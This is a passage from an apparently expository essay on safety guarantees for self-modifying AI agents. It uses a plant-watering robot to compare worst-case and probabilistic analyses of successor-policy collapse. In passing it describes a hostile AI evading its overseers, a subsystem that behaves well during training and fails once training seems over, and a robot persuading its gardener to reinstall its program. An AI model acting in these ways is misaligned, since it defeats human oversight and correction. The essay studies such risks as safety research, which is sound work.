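Ten bits give 1,024 versions, which can be ordered so that each differs from the next by one bit. The robot can therefore reach version 689 by flipping one bit per step. The limit on each edit only changes how the robot has to number its versions.

Small steps matter to the worst-case argument because they can add up to large changes. If large changes had to happen in one step, a limit on each step would rule out the harmful series, and we could learn little about real agents from the unlimited agent's failure. In the word game, non-words blocked many paths, but nothing blocks this one because every version before the last waters perfectly.

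Limiting the number of versions works better. If a version can differ from the original in at most two of the ten bits, there are only 56 versions. Within 56 steps, the robot must either reach a version that waits or return to an earlier version and repeat itself. Waiting even once that early would reduce the total value, measured from the first step, by at least 0.99⁵⁵, or about 0.58. This exceeds the tolerance of 0.1, so a 0.1-optimizer with these versions would water forever.

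The same argument works for any robot with up to 230 versions, because missing a single watering before step 231 loses more than 0.1. The argument fails if the robot can keep count somewhere else, such as on its whiteboard.

### When the guarantee does not carry over

A weaker agent has fewer options, and it may be unable to stay the same. An unlimited robot could keep its first program. Suppose instead that the robot has to replace its program every month, and the best replacement is always one per cent less likely to leave the soil moist than the current one. Even if the robot is perfectly rational and picks the best replacement each time, after 69 months it is only half as likely to keep the soil moist as it was at the start.

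The guarantee also requires that modifications do not themselves affect the environment. Tětek and colleagues model self-modification as separate from the agent's actions in the world, which suits a robot that edits its code through a maintenance port. If the gardener removes the port, the robot has to change itself by acting on the world, perhaps by persuading her to install a different program. This takes time, during which the plant may need water, and she may react to the attempt. Removing the port therefore makes the robot weaker, but it also makes the robot fit the theorem's assumptions less well.

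The unlimited agent also knows exactly what each edit does. The guarantee still holds if the agent has fewer edits available, but it can fail if the agent understands them less well. Suppose the robot can flip only the bit that determines whether it waters dry or moist soil, and it believes that this bit controls the colour of a light. It can barely modify itself, yet it could ruin its performance with one edit. Like the ignorant agent of Theorem 15, it would see no difference between harmful and harmless edits.

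A robot that misunderstands an edit selects a worse successor than it intended. In the model of Tětek and colleagues, this is an error of choice, for which the limit grows exponentially. It is not an error of knowledge, because an agent's beliefs in the model concern what it will observe, and it is never wrong about which policy it is selecting. Errors of knowledge are less worrying because the limit for them stays constant.

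### The case for assuming the worst

Everitt and colleagues prefer a result about all optimal policies to one about a single good policy because, for safety, they want to show "that things cannot go wrong rather than things can go right".

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* compares worst-case assumptions to those of cryptographers, who assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although this is usually false. A method that keeps messages private under that assumption also works when nobody is listening, but a method designed for when nobody is listening may fail when somebody is. A commenter on the piece adds that the worst case is often much easier to think about than realistic cases. The proof of the exponential bound, for example, takes only a few lines because it requires no theory of how agents make mistakes.

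A stronger reason for assuming the worst case is that optimization can find weak points. If a search has selected a proposal to look good by an agent's prior expectations, Demski and Garrabrant doubt that those same expectations can reveal its problems. They also analyze quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-looking fraction of their options. Their analysis puts a limit on the damage without assuming anything about where the errors are.

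Suppose the robot has 1,000 possible programs and overrates them by 0.01 on average, so its overestimates add up to 10. If it picks a program at random, it will overrate that program by 0.01 on average. If it picks at random from the ten that look best, all the overestimates might belong to those ten, for an average of 1 each. If it always picks the single best-looking program, it might overrate that one by the full 10. In general, if the average error is c and the robot picks at random from the top fraction f, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. This worst-case limit is useful if the designer knows the average error.

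Worst-case assumptions can also test designs. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky asks whether an AI would still be safe if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. If not, he asks why anyone would write a program held in check only by its ignorance and weakness. *Robustness to Scale* similarly recommends designs that do not depend on the system being too weak to cause trouble.

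Demski and Garrabrant add that a system should fail safely if it is less powerful than expected. A design might be safe when it maximizes some function exactly but become increasingly misaligned when it only approximates the maximum. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent has this weakness. It stays safe with unlimited power to edit itself, but loses its safety guarantee when its choices are slightly imperfect. A design can therefore pass a test that assumes perfect abilities and still be unsafe with the abilities it has.

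A commenter on *Robustness to Scale* sees no strong reason for concern if developers can verify that a component is well above the level at which the whole system would fail. This is reasonable for a component that stays the same, but a self-modifying agent may replace the component after the check, so developers would have to keep checking.

### When the worst case misleads

The main objection is that the worst case may be very unlikely. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that people often confuse a process that works against them with one that merely might produce something bad. Blocking most of the ways a hostile AI could get past its overseers achieves little, because it will use one that remains. But training does not search for harmful policies. If half the policies it might find are safe, there is about an even chance of getting a safe one. The risk from training therefore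 depends on how common bad policies are, rather than on whether any exist.

An ε-optimizer isn't trying to collapse either. Discounting gives distant flaws less weight, so the agent's tolerance allows late failures more readily than early ones. If the agent fails, it is therefore more likely to fail late, but the tolerance gives it no reason to choose a flawed successor over a sound one.

Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which looking at the average case seems to help very little. Someone wants a program that prints 1 forever, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be certain that a program is safe just by watching it run, an observer would have to wait as long as the slowest failure among all programs of that length. This waiting time is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function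 as programs get longer. The number of programs grows only exponentially, so even after dividing by that number to get an average, the waiting time still grows faster than any computable function.

For example, suppose that of 1,024 possible programs, 512 are safe, 511 print 0 immediately and one prints 0 after a trillion steps. Averaged over all the programs, the necessary waiting time is still nearly a billion steps. But someone who watches for only one step rules out all but one of the bad programs. A program picked at random from the remaining 513 has a 99.8 per cent chance of being safe. Whether this is good enough depends on how bad a failure would be, and on whether something makes the remaining bad program more likely to be picked.

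A worst-case bound may also be vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out. From step 689 onwards, the exponential bound allows a loss of 100 out of 100, so every agent meets it, even one that never waters. Nayebi's bound on the chance of a safety violation also soon becomes vacuous unless the agent's errors are tiny. Tětek and colleagues concede that their approach may be too pessimistic, or even impossible in some settings, such as quantum physics.

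A vacuous bound is not evidence that an agent will fail, since a better proof might give a tighter one. But the chain of policies shows that no proof can lower the exponential bound by much, so designers who want a better guarantee have to add an assumption, such as a limit on the number of versions or regular correction by people.

The worst case is also not always the best one to work on. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* describes a model in which the chance of avoiding disaster follows a logistic, or S-shaped, curve as safety research progresses. The curve's slope is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the chance of disaster, so it is about 25 times as steep at p = 0.5 as at 0.01 or 0.99. Extra progress therefore helps most when the outcome is uncertain. Under this model, someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should work on situations worse than they expect, and someone who thinks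 it is likely should work on situations better than they expect.

### What a probabilistic analysis would need

Tětek and colleagues recommend modelling both the agent's rationality and its modifications as random processes, which might show how large safety margins need to be. They consider methods from statistical physics and information theory promising. They also suspect that in many realistic models, losses would depend on time and the size of errors in much the same way as in their own model.

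A simple calculation suggests that this depends on how one error affects the next. Suppose that at every handover, a rare sensor reading makes the robot select a successor that never waters again. If the chance of such a reading is always about one in 99,000, the robot is still a 0.1-optimizer at the start. The robot is also a 0.1-optimizer at the start if the chance begins at about one in 200,000 and rises by half a per cent at each handover, because later versions are worse at choosing successors.

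| Cause of collapse | Collapsed by step 689 | Steps until half have collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of policies | 100% | 688 |
| Constant chance at each handover | 0.7% | About 69,000 |
| Rising chance at each handover | 3% | About 1,300 |

All three robots have the same initial tolerance, and without correction all of them will almost certainly collapse eventually. But they give the gardener very different amounts of time. With a constant chance, the expected loss at first grows roughly linearly, by about 0.001 per step. The growth becomes exponential if each version chooses worse than the one before.

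An analyst would need to know how often agents choose bad successors, whether a flawed version is more likely to choose another flawed one, which edits are possible, and whether many copies of an agent might fail for the same reason.

This information could be difficult to collect. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of collapse is below one in 99,000 per handover, the gardener would have to observe about 296,000 independent handovers without a collapse. Early trials might also mislead her, since 97 per cent of the robots with a rising chance of collapse would still be watering at step 689.

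Probabilities estimated from past trials are also unreliable if something inside the agent chooses when to fail. Demski and Garrabrant describe a subsystem that behaves well during training and waits for signs that training is over. Such a failure is an error "carefully placed to do the most damage", and a low average error rate during training would not rule it out.

An analysis can combine worst-case and probabilistic assumptions. The error budget of Wu and colleagues assumes the worst about which edits an agent will propose, and uses probability only for the test results, where the tester controls the sampling.
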